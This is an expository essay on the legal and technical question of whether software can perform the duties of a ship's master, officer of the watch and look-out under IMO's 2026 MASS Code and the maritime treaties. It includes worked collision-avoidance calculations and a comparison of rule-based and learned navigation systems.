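# Whether an algorithm may take over the duties of a ship's bridge team: the master, the look-out and the officer of the watch on a fully autonomous ship

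## The bridge team and the fully autonomous ship

A maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) is a ship that can, to a varying degree, operate independently of human interaction. The term covers both a freighter whose crew leaves part of the navigation to software for a few hours and a ship that crosses an ocean with nobody on board. Crewless ships are still few, but trials are becoming more common, according to the International Maritime Organization (IMO, 2026), the United Nations agency that sets shipping rules. Its *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* mentions Japan's MEGURI 2040 programme, whose trials involve four vessels and two remote operations centres. A remote operations centre is a place away from the ship from which people can operate some or all of its functions.

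Maritime law makes people responsible for the safe conduct of a ship. A master commands the ship, an officer of the watch navigates it for a few hours at a time, and a look-out watches and listens for danger. With a helmsman when the ship needs one, they make up the bridge team. In May 2026 IMO adopted its first safety code for autonomous ships, the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2026), or MASS Code. In the preamble, IMO acknowledges that its earlier rules assume at least a minimum crew on board. There is still dispute over how much of the bridge team's work an algorithm may legally do on a ship where a human acts only in emergencies. The algorithm may follow rules and calculations that people wrote in advance, or its behaviour may come from training on data or simulation. The Code covers both because IMO made it "technology neutral".

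### An ordinary watch

On a conventional ship, whose crew works on board, the officers divide the day at sea into watches, commonly of four hours. *Watchkeeping Standards* (2013), published by the Australian Maritime Safety Authority (AMSA), reprints the international standards for these watches. The master must make sure that the watch arrangements are adequate, but need not be on the bridge. The officer of the watch represents the master and navigates the ship under the master's general direction. This officer has primary responsibility for safe navigation and for obeying the collision rules. If the master comes onto the bridge, the officer remains responsible until the master specifically takes over and both of them understand that this has happened.

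The look-out keeps watch by sight, hearing and any other available means. Under the standards, the look-out watches for other ships as well as aircraft in distress, shipwrecked people, wrecks and debris. The look-out may have no other duty that would interfere with this one, and except on some small ships the person steering does not count as the look-out. In daylight the officer of the watch may be the sole look-out if the situation is clearly safe and help can reach the bridge immediately. This permission does not cover the hours of darkness, so the normal minimum at night is two people.

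At the start of a watch, the relieving officer checks the ship's position, course and speed, reads the master's standing orders, and finds out which ships are nearby. At night, the officer must also let their eyes adjust to the dark before taking over. If the ship is manoeuvring to avoid a hazard, the officers must postpone the handover until the manoeuvre is finished. During the watch, the officer checks the ship's progress against the planned route, takes compass bearings of approaching ships to detect a risk of collision early, and works out the compass error at least once. Most ships on an ocean passage steer by autopilot, which the officer must test manually at least once a watch. Machines therefore already do some of the bridge team's work, but an officer on the bridge has to check them.

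The officer must call the master immediately in a number of situations. AMSA reproduces the list:

- poor visibility, whether the ship has met it or the officer expects it
- traffic that causes concern
- difficulty in keeping the course
- land or a navigation mark that fails to appear on time, or appears unexpectedly
- a breakdown of the engines, the steering gear, the radio or essential navigational equipment
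- possible weather damage, ice, or a drifting wreck
- any other emergency, or any doubt

An instrument could in principle register most of these triggers. Doubt is different because the officer has to notice the limits of his or her own understanding. An officer who calls the master must still act without waiting if safety requires immediate action.

Two further rules matter a great deal for automation. The bridge must never be unattended, and the officer must not leave it until another officer takes over. IMO's *Standards regarding watchkeeping*, the 2010 conference text of the same rules, also requires that watchkeepers get at least 10 hours of rest in any 24 hours and 77 hours in any seven days, with limited exceptions. One person therefore cannot keep the bridge manned across an ocean, which is partly why a conventional ship carries several qualified navigators.

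### The four treaties

Four treaties govern these arrangements. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) sets out the rights and duties of States at sea, including the duty of the flag State, where a ship is registered, to ensure that a qualified master and officers have charge of it. The 1974 International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) sets minimum standards for the construction, equipment and operation of merchant ships. Its subjects include safety of navigation, according to the treaty database entry *International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) 1974* from LegaCarta. The 1978 convention on seafarers' training, certification and watchkeeping (STCW) governs who may keep a watch and how, and sets the standards for the ordinary watch. The 1972 collision regulations (COLREG) govern how vessels keep clear of one another. Their 41 rules cover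 steering and sailing, lights, and sound signals, according to IMO's *COLREG*.

Each flag State applies these treaties to its own ships through its maritime authority, which the treaties call the Administration. The MASS Code supplements the treaties. IMO states in the preamble that the Code and the use of autonomous ships must conform to UNCLOS. Under the chapter on navigation, an autonomous ship is expected to comply with COLREG and the navigation requirements of SOLAS. It has no privilege over a conventional ship, so its empty bridge does not oblige other vessels to give it extra room.

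### From degrees of autonomy to modes of operation

IMO first approached the subject by sorting ships into classes. Between 2018 and 2021 it carried out a regulatory scoping exercise, a review of its treaties to find out which provisions would obstruct autonomous ships or fail to fit them. For that review it used four degrees of autonomy:

1. Seafarers on board operate the ship with the help of automated processes and decision support. Some operations may at times run unsupervised, with seafarers ready to take control.
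2. People at another location control the ship, and seafarers on board can take over.
3. People at another location control the ship, and there are no seafarers on board.
4. The ship is fully autonomous: its operating system makes decisions and determines actions by itself.

IMO's scale of autonomy was good enough for a review of treaties, but it is awkward to use for approving a real ship because it does not separate where the people are from who makes the decisions. A ship navigated entirely by software while a crew sleeps below fits the first degree on one reading and the fourth on another. IMO accepted at the time that one voyage might involve several degrees, for example when people steer the ship out of harbour and software takes over in open water.

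The MASS Code replaces the single label for the ship with a mode of operation for each function. A function is autonomous or remotely operated, with or without people on board, and its mode may change between phases of a voyage. IMO expects the owner to describe all this in a Concept of Operations, which identifies the agent (in the Code, a human or software) that performs each function, the agent that supervises it, and where each agent is.

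"Autonomous" has a narrower meaning in the Code than in ordinary speech. It applies to processes or equipment "designed and verified to, under specified conditions, determine control action(s) without human intervention". A control action may be acquiring information, analysing it, making a decision or carrying the decision out. An autonomous navigation system is one that can navigate the ship without human intervention under specified conditions. The Code divides navigation into four sub-functions, which correspond fairly well to the work of an ordinary watch. Any or all of them may be autonomous.

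| Work on the bridge | Who does it on a conventional ship | Sub-function in the MASS Code |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the route | The master ensures that there is a plan; the officer verifies each course before using it | Voyage planning |
| Watching, listening and using the radar | The look-out and the officer | Situational awareness |
| Judging the risk of collision or grounding and acting on it | The officer, who calls the master if traffic causes concern | Collision and grounding avoidance |
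| Steering, and checking course, speed and position | A helmsman or the autopilot, under the officer's eye | Route execution and monitoring |

The right-hand column does not include calling the master, which IMO deals with through alerts. For example, the navigation system should alert the master if conditions require a departure from the voyage plan. The alerts for the ship as a whole include one for a critical system that is about to exceed its design limits.

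Both definitions depend heavily on the phrase "under specified conditions". These conditions make up the ship's operational envelope, which describes what the ship can do and its limits. The envelope covers the area of operation, the traffic, the weather and the division of tasks between humans and systems. The Code's guidance gives an example of a traffic limit, no more than "X" ships within six nautical miles, and leaves the number to the applicant and the Administration. When the ship cannot stay within its envelope, it should enter a fallback state, which the designers have defined beforehand and which must not itself create an intolerable risk. Calling a ship autonomous therefore means little unless its envelope is known, because the definition covers a system that can navigate unaided in an empty ocean in good weather as well as one that could manage the Dover Strait in fog.

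The line between ordinary automation and autonomy is less clear than the definitions suggest. IMO states that enhanced automation alone does not make a ship a MASS. The ship must have autonomous or remotely operated technology that augments or replaces functions the crew would otherwise perform. Read literally, that could describe an autopilot, which has replaced the helmsman for most of an ocean passage and chooses rudder movements on its own. In practice, the boundary depends on the Code's rule on application, under which the Code applies when the Administration considers compliance with the other instruments impracticable or insufficient. A ship on autopilot can comply with the existing rules as long as an officer is on the bridge, but an empty bridge is clearly hard to reconcile with the rule that someone must always be there.

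### Three positions for the human

When a ship's function is autonomous, the people connected with the ship can still have different roles. For example, when another vessel approaches on a crossing course, the navigation system may calculate a turn to starboard. If it displays the turn as advice and does nothing until a person accepts it or chooses something else, that person decides, whether on the bridge or in a remote operations centre. A person supervises if the system makes the turn itself while they follow the situation on a screen, understand what the system is doing, and can stop it.

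A human is out of the loop when they neither make nor approve the system's decisions in normal operation. The system detects the other vessel, turns, passes clear and resumes its course, and nobody learns of the encounter unless they read the log. A person becomes involved only when an alarm sounds. Unlike a supervisor, who already has a picture of the traffic when trouble starts, this person must build one from nothing, possibly in the few minutes before a collision.

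Discussions of crewless ships often confuse remote operation with autonomy. A remote operator is a qualified person who operates functions of the ship from a remote operations centre, and may steer it by hand over a satellite link. A human then makes every decision even though the bridge is empty. An officer can also sit on the bridge of a ship that navigates itself and take no part in navigating it.

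Two parts of the MASS Code differ on the third position. The definition of an agent allows software to supervise as well as to perform, so under that definition one program could watch over another. In the chapter on operations, IMO is stricter. It starts from the understanding that operating a ship without any human interaction "has limitations", and expects the responsible crew and remote operators to be always able and prepared to take over. They should also have ample time and enough information to do so. Whether a person who waits for an alarm is "prepared" in this sense depends on how early the alarm comes.

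### What IMO adopted in May 2026

IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the MASS Code at its 111th session, held in London from 13 to 22 May 2026, and invited governments to give effect to it on 1 July 2026. The Code applies to cargo ships under SOLAS, which the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) describes as ships of 500 gross tonnage or more. IMO also invites governments to apply it to smaller autonomous ships as far as practicable. The Code does not cover passenger ships, high-speed cargo craft, warships, or government ships on non-commercial service. The standard throughout is the level of safety that people expect of a conventional ship.

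The Code is non-mandatory, so its provisions use "should" where a treaty would use "shall". A flag State may base its approval of a ship on the Code but does not have to, and the duties in the four treaties remain binding. IMO plans to make the Code mandatory after an experience-building phase, in which States and industry collect data on ships that operate under it. The mandatory version is due to be drafted in 2028, adopted by 1 July 2030 and brought into force on 1 January 2032 through a new chapter XVI of SOLAS.

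Several delegations thought this timetable unrealistic and proposed 2036 for entry into force. According to IMO, the working group that drafted the road map conceded that 2032 was ambitious but kept 2030 as the target for adoption and said it might have to revisit the date. Some speakers also pointed out that many developing countries lack the technical expertise to oversee such ships, and the Cook Islands asked what would become of the large number of seafarers who would need other work.

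The sceptics have reason to doubt the dates, because the mandatory code is supposed to rest on operational experience and few fully crewless ships exist to provide it. In May the committee also ran out of time to draft a framework for collecting the data, and passed that job to its 112th session. According to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026), that meeting runs from 14 to 18 December 2026, so as of early December it has produced no outcome. The road map includes an assessment of whether the mandatory code is mature enough, which could change the date it enters into force. It seems safer to treat 2032 as the earliest likely date than as a forecast.

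### A cargo ship at night

Suppose a cargo ship is several days into an ocean passage at two in the morning. The weather is fair, the equipment works, and the ship is within its operational envelope. On a conventional ship, the officer of the watch and a look-out are on the dark bridge, and the master is asleep. The look-out sees a faint white light ahead and reports it. The officer looks for it on the radar, takes two bearings a few minutes apart, and alters course if there is a risk of collision. If the light behaves strangely, the officer calls the master.

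In the fully autonomous case, no one is on the bridge, and an autonomous navigation system performs all four navigation sub-functions. Cameras, microphones and radar collect the information. Software analyses it, selects a manoeuvre by comparing the predicted paths of the two vessels, and sends commands to the rudder and engine. A remote operator on shore can take control, but in normal operation does not watch the encounter or approve the turn, and is alerted only if the system raises an alarm. In one version, the ship is empty and the master is also ashore. In another, the master and a small crew are asleep below. Under the MASS Code, the ship has a human master in both versions, even though there is no officer on the bridge with eyes adjusted to the dark.

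The law of conventional ships distinguishes performing the tasks of the watch from bearing a duty for how the watch is kept. The master can sleep because a qualified officer has taken over the tasks, but the master still bears a duty for how the watch is kept. The officer bears a duty as well, holds a certificate that an authority can withdraw, and can appear before an inquiry to explain why the ship did not turn. Software could take over all of the officer's tasks without taking over this duty or accountability, so performing the tasks well enough does not settle whether it can replace the officer.

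The Code uses "responsible" in two senses that are easy to confuse. IMO defines an agent as a human or software "responsible for performing or supervising control actions", and elsewhere makes the master responsible for the safe operation of the ship at all times. In the definition, the word need only mean that a job belongs to a particular component, whereas for the master it means that a person must answer for the result.

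Each duty of the bridge team raises two questions. The first is whether an algorithm may perform the task, which depends on whether the law allows something other than a person to do it and whether the system can do it well enough. The second is whether an algorithm may bear the duty, or whether a human being must bear it even when no human made the decision. Sea trials and simulations can provide evidence on whether the system performs well enough, but they cannot establish who is answerable when it does not.

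## How a navigation algorithm decides

To avoid another vessel, a crewless ship's navigation system has to detect and track that vessel, predict its movement, classify the encounter under COLREG, and then choose and execute a manoeuvre. An officer does much the same, often without separating the steps. Separating them matters for the legal argument because few people object to a machine measuring a distance or holding a course, but deciding which vessel gives way and how far to turn is the core of the officer's job.

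### From detection to the rudder

The algorithm first detects other ships through sensors that provide very different kinds of data. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) explain in *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* that radar measures the distance and bearing of surrounding vessels, while a camera provides an image in which software still has to find the ship. The automatic identification system (AIS) receives radio messages in which other ships report their identity, position, course and speed. Each source has weaknesses. For example, a camera cannot see through haze, and a crew can switch off its ship's AIS.

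A single radar echo gives a position but no course or speed. Tracking software links echoes from successive sweeps into one object and estimates its motion from the change in position. Any error or delay at this stage affects every later step. *The Branching-Course MPC Algorithm for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (2019) describes sea trials in which the other vessel's AIS sent accurate but infrequent data, so the avoidance system used a slightly outdated course and speed for that vessel.

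Most systems predict the other ship's path by assuming that it will hold its course and speed. Some use a trained model instead. *Multi-vessel Interaction-Aware Trajectory Prediction and Collision Risk Assessment* (2025) forecasts the tracks of neighbouring ships in parallel and flags any pair predicted to pass too close. In its example, two ships would come within 226 metres of each other, but only after 101.6 minutes. Either ship could change course many times before then, so avoidance systems often ignore conflicts beyond a set time.

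The system then has to classify the encounter. For two power-driven vessels on the open sea, COLREG distinguishes head-on, crossing and overtaking encounters, and the class determines who must act. A program needs a numerical limit for each class, but Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation*, point out that COLREG gives no angle for a head-on encounter. Earlier researchers used either 15 or 5 degrees on each side of dead ahead, and Patil and colleagues chose 5. If another ship approaches from 10 degrees on the port bow, the encounter is head-on under the 15-degree limit, and both ships must turn to starboard. Under the 5-degree limit it is a crossing, so the ship that carries the system is the stand-on vessel and must hold its course.

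Fuzzy logic avoids sharp cut-offs. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) reports a method that assigns terms such as "safe passing distance" a value between 0 and 1, then combines these values into advice ranging from "slightly adjust" to "strongly avoid". A person still has to choose the curve that converts a distance in miles into a value.

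Execution, the last step, is the most like existing automation. In the *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* (2025), a rule-based component places waypoints around the other vessel. A separate controller then steers the ship along those waypoints, within the limits of how fast the ship can turn and change speed.

### The closest point of approach

Most methods of choosing a manoeuvre rely on two numbers. The closest point of approach is the moment when two ships are nearest to each other, if both keep their present course and speed. The system needs the distance at that moment and the time left until it. Dietrich, Imagawa and colleagues (2026) give both as vector formulas in *Expressiveness, Equivalence, and Uncertainty in Velocity Obstacles and Closest Point of Approach*. Let **p** be the other ship's position relative to own ship, and **v** its velocity relative to own ship.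 Then:

time to closest approach = −(**p** · **v**) / |**v**|²

distance at closest approach = |**v** × **p**| / |**v**|

Suppose own ship steers north at 15 knots. Another ship, 6 nautical miles away and 45 degrees on the starboard bow, steers west at 15 knots. The other ship's position **p**, in miles east and north of own ship, is (4.24, 4.24). Its velocity is (−15, 0) and own ship's is (0, 15), so the relative velocity **v** is (−15, −15). The time to closest approach is 127.3 / 450 = 0.283 hours, or 17 minutes, and the distance at that point is zero. An officer would reach the same conclusion without algebra, because the other ship's compass bearing stays at 045 degrees while the range falls.

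Own ship has the other on its starboard side, so it is the give-way vessel and should avoid crossing ahead if circumstances allow. If it turns 60 degrees to starboard at once, its velocity becomes (13.0, 7.5) and **v** becomes (−28.0, −7.5). The ships then pass after 10.8 minutes at a distance of about 3.0 miles. This distance shrinks in proportion to the delay, so if own ship waits until the ships are 3 miles apart, the same turn gives only 1.5 miles. These figures assume that the ship turns instantly, which a loaded freighter cannot do.

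An algorithm needs both the distance between two ships at their closest approach and the time until they reach it. Dietrich and colleagues show that a small distance indicates a future collision only if the time is positive, since two ships that have already passed close by can still have a small calculated distance. To account for measurement error, a system can calculate a range of possible distances and a range of possible times, but the worst distance may belong to one possible motion of the other ship and the worst time to another. Checking the two ranges separately therefore ignores which distances and times occur together.

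### How a pre-programmed system reaches the turn

The simplest kind of program is little more than a checklist. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), the system treats another ship as a threat if the two ships are getting closer and their closest approach will come within a set time and a set distance. It picks the ship with the highest risk score, sets half throttle and turns to starboard by a fixed angle. In the worked crossing, it would turn by 60 degrees only if its designers had chosen that angle.

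More capable systems compare alternative manoeuvres. The planner in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) generates candidates, each a constant change to the autopilot's course and speed. For each candidate, it simulates the ship's track, predicts the other vessels' movements and adds up seven penalties. One is for collision risk and two concern COLREG. The others are for departures from the planned course and speed, and for changes from the course and speed chosen last time. The planner selects the candidate with the lowest total, the ship follows it for five seconds, and then the planner runs again.

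The table shows the results of this kind of search for the crossing example, assuming the designers want the ships to pass about three miles apart.

| Candidate | Closest distance (miles) | Time to it (minutes) | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep course and speed | 0.0 | 17.0 | Collision |
| 30° to starboard | 1.6 | 13.4 | Collision risk, since the ships pass too close |
| 60° to starboard | 3.0 | 10.8 | Moderate departure from the course |
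| 90° to starboard | 4.2 | 8.5 | Large departure from the course |
| 60° to port | 3.0 | 40.1 | Breach of COLREG, since own ship crosses ahead |
| Half speed, same course | 1.9 | 20.4 | Collision risk and loss of speed |

The planner chooses the turn of 60 degrees to starboard, provided that the designers have weighted the costs sensibly. The turn to port gives the same passing distance, so a planner that used distance alone would rate the two turns equally. The COLREG cost ranks the turn to port lower because it would unlawfully take the ship across the other's bow.

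Patil and colleagues use a different method, based on the velocity obstacle, which is the set of all combinations of course and speed that would lead to a collision. Their program calculates this set when both the time to closest approach and the distance at that point have fallen below set thresholds. It rules out those velocities, along with any that would pass on the wrong side under COLREG, and picks the remaining velocity closest to the planned one. It repeats the calculation ten times a second and stops the ship if no velocity remains.

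With a required clearance of three miles in the worked crossing, the nearest velocity that formula permits is 5.5 knots on a course of 030 degrees. Own ship would turn 30 degrees instead of 60 and lose almost two-thirds of its speed. (In the simulations by Patil and colleagues, the ships passed much closer, at 550 to 600 metres.) The result is safe on paper, but few officers would choose it. One of the four experienced officers who tried the system of Jose and colleagues remarked that ships rarely slow down to avoid a collision unless they must. Both programs have the same data and follow the same rule, but their results differ because one penalises a change of speed separately and the other measures only the overall change in velocity.

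### How a learned system reaches it

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in a simulator, receives a numerical reward or penalty, and adjusts itself over millions of steps to collect more reward. It learns a policy, usually a neural network, that turns each situation directly into an action instead of choosing from a list of manoeuvres with a score for each.

Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025), in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, used reinforcement learning to train a neural network for encounters between two ships on the open sea. Every 15 seconds the network receives eleven numbers describing its own ship's speed and rate of turn, the other ship's distance, direction, speed and heading, and the way to the destination. It then outputs a change in speed and a change in rate of turn. The reward used in training rises with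 progress to the destination and falls with sharp control movements, unusual speeds, close passes and breaches of COLREG.

Müller and colleagues wrote COLREG's give-way duties in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen and when, so that the duties could be part of a reward. Each ship has a protected zone with a radius of 900 metres. An encounter exists only if the zones would overlap on present courses and the other ship is less than seven minutes away at the present relative speed. If an encounter has lasted 60 seconds, the give-way ship must turn by at least 20 degrees within the next 75 seconds and be off the collision course within 150.

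With these settings, the crossing in the worked example is not yet an encounter at six miles. It becomes one about ten minutes later, when the ships are roughly 2.5 miles apart. After the 60-second wait they are 2.1 miles apart, and a turn of 20 degrees would meet the minimum but leave a passing distance of only 0.4 miles, well inside the protected zones. At constant speed, own ship would need to turn by about 55 degrees. The reward therefore pushes the network towards a turn close to the one in the table, although nobody has specified that figure. It may equally push the network to turn earlier, so that no encounter arises. A designer who wanted the turn at six miles would have to lengthen the seven minutes, then retrain and retest the network.

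Random traffic contains few difficult encounters, so Müller and colleagues generated them during training. A search program looked for lawful movements by the other ship that made the current policy break the rules, and these counterexamples were added to the training material. The resulting policies obeyed the rules more often, but still broke them in about one in ten of the ordinary encounters that required a manoeuvre. Other rewards can outweigh the reward for obeying the rules. In some runs, the ship carried on towards its destination without trying to avoid the other ship, and this happened more often when training did not include the counterexamples.

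A network can also learn by imitating recorded ship traffic. *JaxNaviSim* (2026) provides a simulator for policies trained this way, and their collision rates become apparent only when the simulator runs them.

### Where the judgement lies

Once someone sets a course of 060 degrees, an autopilot finds the rudder movements that bring the ship to that course and hold it there. A collision-avoidance system itself decides that the course should be 060 degrees. IMO's MASS Code allows either to be autonomous, but the difference matters more in an argument about the older treaties. The long use of machines to steer ships, which supporters of automation can fairly cite, is a precedent only for following a course that has already been chosen.

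The timing of the judgement also matters. An officer decides during the watch how close is too close for this ship in this weather, whereas an algorithm's designers decide it once, long before the voyage, when they set the limit at 5 degrees, 900 metres or seven minutes. The computer calculates on the spot but cannot reconsider the limit. One can defend this as human judgement exercised early, much as a master's standing orders settle in advance when the officer must call the master. The comparison is only partly convincing, because an officer with standing orders can recognise a situation the master did not foresee.

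That defence fits a learned policy less well. Müller and colleagues chose the aims, limits and penalties, so human judgement went into the system. But training determined how far a ship in a given position should turn, and no designer or officer decided it. If a rule calls for a person's judgement about the particular case, a defender of a pre-programmed system can at least point to a formula that a person chose for cases of that kind.

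The remaining difference is in how people can know what the system will do. An inspector can read a pre-programmed rule and find the line that makes the ship turn to starboard. An inspector can also read the weights of a neural network, but the individual numbers have no meaning on their own, so people learn how the network behaves mainly by testing it. Even a readable formula can surprise its readers, as the drop to 5.5 knots shows. A manufacturer may also refuse to disclose its code, in which case a flag State can judge even a simple rule only by its behaviour. This is the problem of "black-box" systems in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment*, and it does not depend on whether the system uses machine learning.

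A ship may well combine these methods. For example, a trained network can recognise vessels in camera images and pass the results to a hand-written planner. Describing each step as learned or hand-written is therefore more useful than labelling the whole ship.

### What the MASS Code asks of software

Chapter 10 of the MASS Code sets out principles for software on autonomous ships, whether that software is a checklist of thresholds or a neural network. Four of these principles are particularly hard for a learned system to meet.

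**Defined limits.** Software should have an explicit operational design domain, the range of conditions in which it can work as intended. Elsewhere in the Code, IMO adds that the system should be able to detect whether it is within this range. A neural network has no such built-in boundary and will return an action for any input, however unfamiliar. Designers can solve much of this problem with ordinary code around the network that counts nearby ships, checks speeds and raises an alert. A learned system can therefore satisfy this principle, but perhaps only in waters with little traffic. Müller and colleagues trained for two power-driven ships, and they warn that applying two-ship rules to more vessels can create conflicts. For example, a ship might have to hold its course for a vessel that is overtaking it and give way to another that is crossing.

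**Traceability.** IMO expects software to be auditable and traceable to the entities that develop, deploy or operate it. It also expects ships to keep data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct automated decisions. A learned system can meet these expectations if the company keeps the exact version of the network and all its inputs. The policy of Müller and colleagues has a memory layer, so its actions depend on earlier observations as well as the latest ones, and a log of only the final moment would not be enough. With a complete record, investigators could replay the encounter more faithfully than they could reconstruct an officer's thoughts.

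Traceability becomes difficult if the network keeps learning at sea. IMO wants testing and assurance throughout the software's life, and an additional survey after major modifications to autonomous functions, which may include software updates. A network that changes itself every night would soon differ from the one the Administration approved. The practical answer is to freeze the network before installation and treat each retraining as an update.

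**Controllability.** How the software makes its decisions hardly affects whether people can take over in time, because the override should be independent of the system it controls. Operators should also be able to verify the system's behaviour at any time. A planner that compares whole manoeuvres can show its intended track on a chart. A learned policy that produces one small control movement every 15 seconds has no planned track to show, but a simulator could run the policy forward and display where it would probably take the ship.

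Explainability is the hardest requirement for a learned system. Software should be transparent and explainable "for all decision-making processes". Jose and colleagues show how this can be done for a pre-programmed planner. Their program compares the proposed manoeuvre with an alternative, finds the criterion on which the proposal gains most, and states it in words. In the worked crossing example, the explanation could be that the turn to starboard raises the passing distance from zero to 3.0 miles, or that a turn to port would breach the crossing rule. The explanation is faithful because the planner used those criteria to choose the manoeuvre.

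If a neural network chose the turn, software could simulate the same two manoeuvres and report the same distances. That would show why the turn was good, but not why the network chose it, and those reasons could differ when the network is wrong.

Whether a bare neural network like the one Müller and colleagues trained complies depends on how one reads the principle. It does not comply if every manoeuvre needs a faithful reason. But IMO also describes the purpose as an "appropriate understanding" of the technology, the development process and the operational methods, with auditable data sources and design procedures. If that is enough, a developer could comply by supplying all of it for a learned system. This second reading fits the wording better, since IMO refers to processes and not to each decision, and it keeps a technology-neutral code from banning one technology. An Administration could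 still insist on the stricter reading because, under another part of the Code, the people who oversee the ship should be able to understand and interpret the system's outputs.

The most promising way to meet chapter 10 is probably to have a network propose actions and pre-programmed rules reject the unlawful ones. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that their policy would need such a safeguard before anyone could guarantee compliance. *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (2024) restricts a learned agent to actions that provably obey a formal version of the collision rules. An inspector can then read the limits on the agent's behaviour, though how it chooses within them remains opaque. The proof's stated assumptions include open sea without fixed obstacles, only one other vessel, and no error in measuring the other vessel's position and motion. Radar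 always has some error, so a ship relying on the proof would also need evidence of how much error the safeguard can tolerate.

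## The look-out: whether sensors can replace sight and hearing

Margat and Stadermann, in *The Application of COLREGs by Autonomous and Unmanned Vessels*, treat Rule 5 of COLREG as the central provision on awareness of a ship's surroundings. The rule is a single sentence with four requirements:

- The duty is continuous. It binds "every vessel" and applies "at all times".
- The vessel must keep a proper look-out "by sight and hearing".
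- It must do this "as well as by all available means appropriate in the prevailing circumstances", which on a modern ship include radar and AIS.
- The look-out must be good enough for "a full appraisal of the situation and of the risk of collision".

A machine's clearest advantage is that it can keep a continuous watch because, as Margat and Stadermann note, it does not get tired or lose attention. Salt on a lens or a power cut can still blind it, so a crewless ship needs spare sensors and a way to detect when one fails. The legal dispute is mostly about the other requirements.

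A program that detects a white light ahead has perceived it, but to appraise it, the program must also work out what sort of vessel carries the light, whether its bearing is changing, and whether the two ships could collide. Both perception and appraisal failed in a collision off Jebel Ali examined in *Legalseas* (2020), a commentary by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright. The master of the outbound *Ever Smart* made out the *Alexandra I* only when that ship switched on its deck lights, three seconds before impact. *Legalseas* suggests that a thermal camera might have revealed the ship much earlier. The bridge team of the *Alexandra I* heard a radio conversation between port control and a tug but misunderstood it, which a better microphone would not have prevented.

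### The argument from the wording

Supporters of replacement can build their case on the text of COLREG:

1. Rule 5 places the duty on the vessel and does not name any person who must look or listen.
2. COLREG does not define "sight and hearing", so a court may read the words by their function, which is to pick up light and sound.
3. Cameras and microphones can perform that function.

If all of this is right, a ship with good enough sensors and software can keep a proper look-out with nobody on board.

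Rule 5 mentions only the vessel, whereas Rule 2 names the owner, master and crew when it deals with the consequences of neglect. The usual objection to relying on this difference is that in 1972 the drafters had no reason to name a person in Rule 5, since every vessel had a crew and only the crew could look. "Every vessel shall" was simply how they phrased a duty. This is sound as history, but it does not show that the drafters meant to forbid crewless ships, because they never considered whether a ship could do without a crew. A crewless ship counts as a vessel, so Rule 5 binds it, but whether it can comply depends on the meaning of "sight and hearing".

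The best textual objection to a functional reading is the phrase "as well as" in Rule 5. It makes instruments an addition to the senses, so a ship that has only instruments seems to omit the first half of the duty. If "sight" already covered every device that detects a ship, the drafters would not have needed to mention other means. A supporter of the functional reading can answer by distinguishing between devices. A camera receives the same light as an eye, and a microphone the same sound as an ear, whereas radar and AIS use radio. On this reading, cameras and microphones provide sight and hearing, radar and AIS belong to the other available means, and neither part of the rule is redundant. A crewless ship with only radar and AIS would therefore breach Rule 5, however good its radar was. Thermal cameras are harder to classify because they form images from heat, which the eye cannot see.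 It would be safer to count them among the additional means.

SOLAS requires a ship with a totally enclosed bridge to have a sound reception system, or some other means, so that the officer can hear signals from outside and tell their direction. Many conventional ships therefore already use microphones to pick up these signals, although a person still listens to them.

For sight, the legal record is less favourable, at least in the United States. According to Marine Link's *Autonomous Cargo Ships and New Collision Regulations* (2022), Congress explained when it enacted the rules for inland waters that electronic observations, such as those from radar, were not meant to replace visual ones. American courts have held that only the human eye can put another vessel "in sight". These statements were obviously aimed at radar, whose echoes lack the lights and outline that an officer uses to judge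 which way a ship is heading. A court could distinguish cameras from radar on that ground, but it would still have to explain why the words "human eye" do not exclude cameras.

Academic writers mostly agree that machines may in principle replace human sight and hearing on the look-out, but they disagree about whether the present text of Rule 5 of COLREG allows this. Zhou and co-authors (*Journal of Navigation*, 2020) accept that computer vision can meet the requirement but think States must amend the rule to admit it. Stępień (2024) and Trowers (2023) think the existing rule can be interpreted to allow it, partly because the wording is vague and COLREG contains no definition that contradicts this reading. Margat and Stadermann, who set out these positions, lean towards the broad reading but think the equipment cannot quite meet the standards expected of it. They also warn against holding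 a crewless ship to exactly the same standards as a crew, since people and machines fail in different ways.

*In the Context of Unmanned Vessels* (Sun, 2021) regards an "electronic lookout" as more effective than a human one but still calls for COLREG to be amended. Under the new text, a look-out would be proper if it achieved what a competent human look-out achieves. This test would remove the argument over what counts as sight, but somebody would have to state how much a competent human look-out detects, and at what distance, which COLREG has never done.

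A flag State cannot easily avoid the choice by certifying a camera as "equivalent" to a look-out. In its review of the treaties, IMO favoured equivalences or interpretations for automated ships with seafarers on board and an amendment for ships without them. Marine Link doubts that COLREG permits equivalences at all. COLREG's exemptions are narrow and concern the lights, shapes and sound equipment of vessels of special construction or purpose. The State would have to argue that looking through a camera is itself a look-out by sight.

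IMO's MASS Code gives that position some support. Under the Code, situational awareness may be autonomous, and an autonomous ship is also expected to comply with COLREG. These provisions are compatible only if sensors and software can satisfy Rule 5 in at least some conditions, or if a person ashore keeps the look-out whenever the ship is under way. The second possibility would leave little of the autonomy that the Code describes. Courts may consider later agreement among the parties when they interpret a treaty, but a non-mandatory code is weak evidence of such agreement, and a national court could disregard it after a collision. The functional reading still seems better, but an owner who relies on it before States amend the rule takes a real legal risk, especially in American waters.

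### "In sight" in fog

COLREG has one set of steering rules for vessels in sight of one another and another for restricted visibility. Under Rule 3(k), in IMO's 2026 edition, two vessels are in sight of one another only if one "can be observed visually" from the other. A camera can therefore change which set of rules a ship's software applies.

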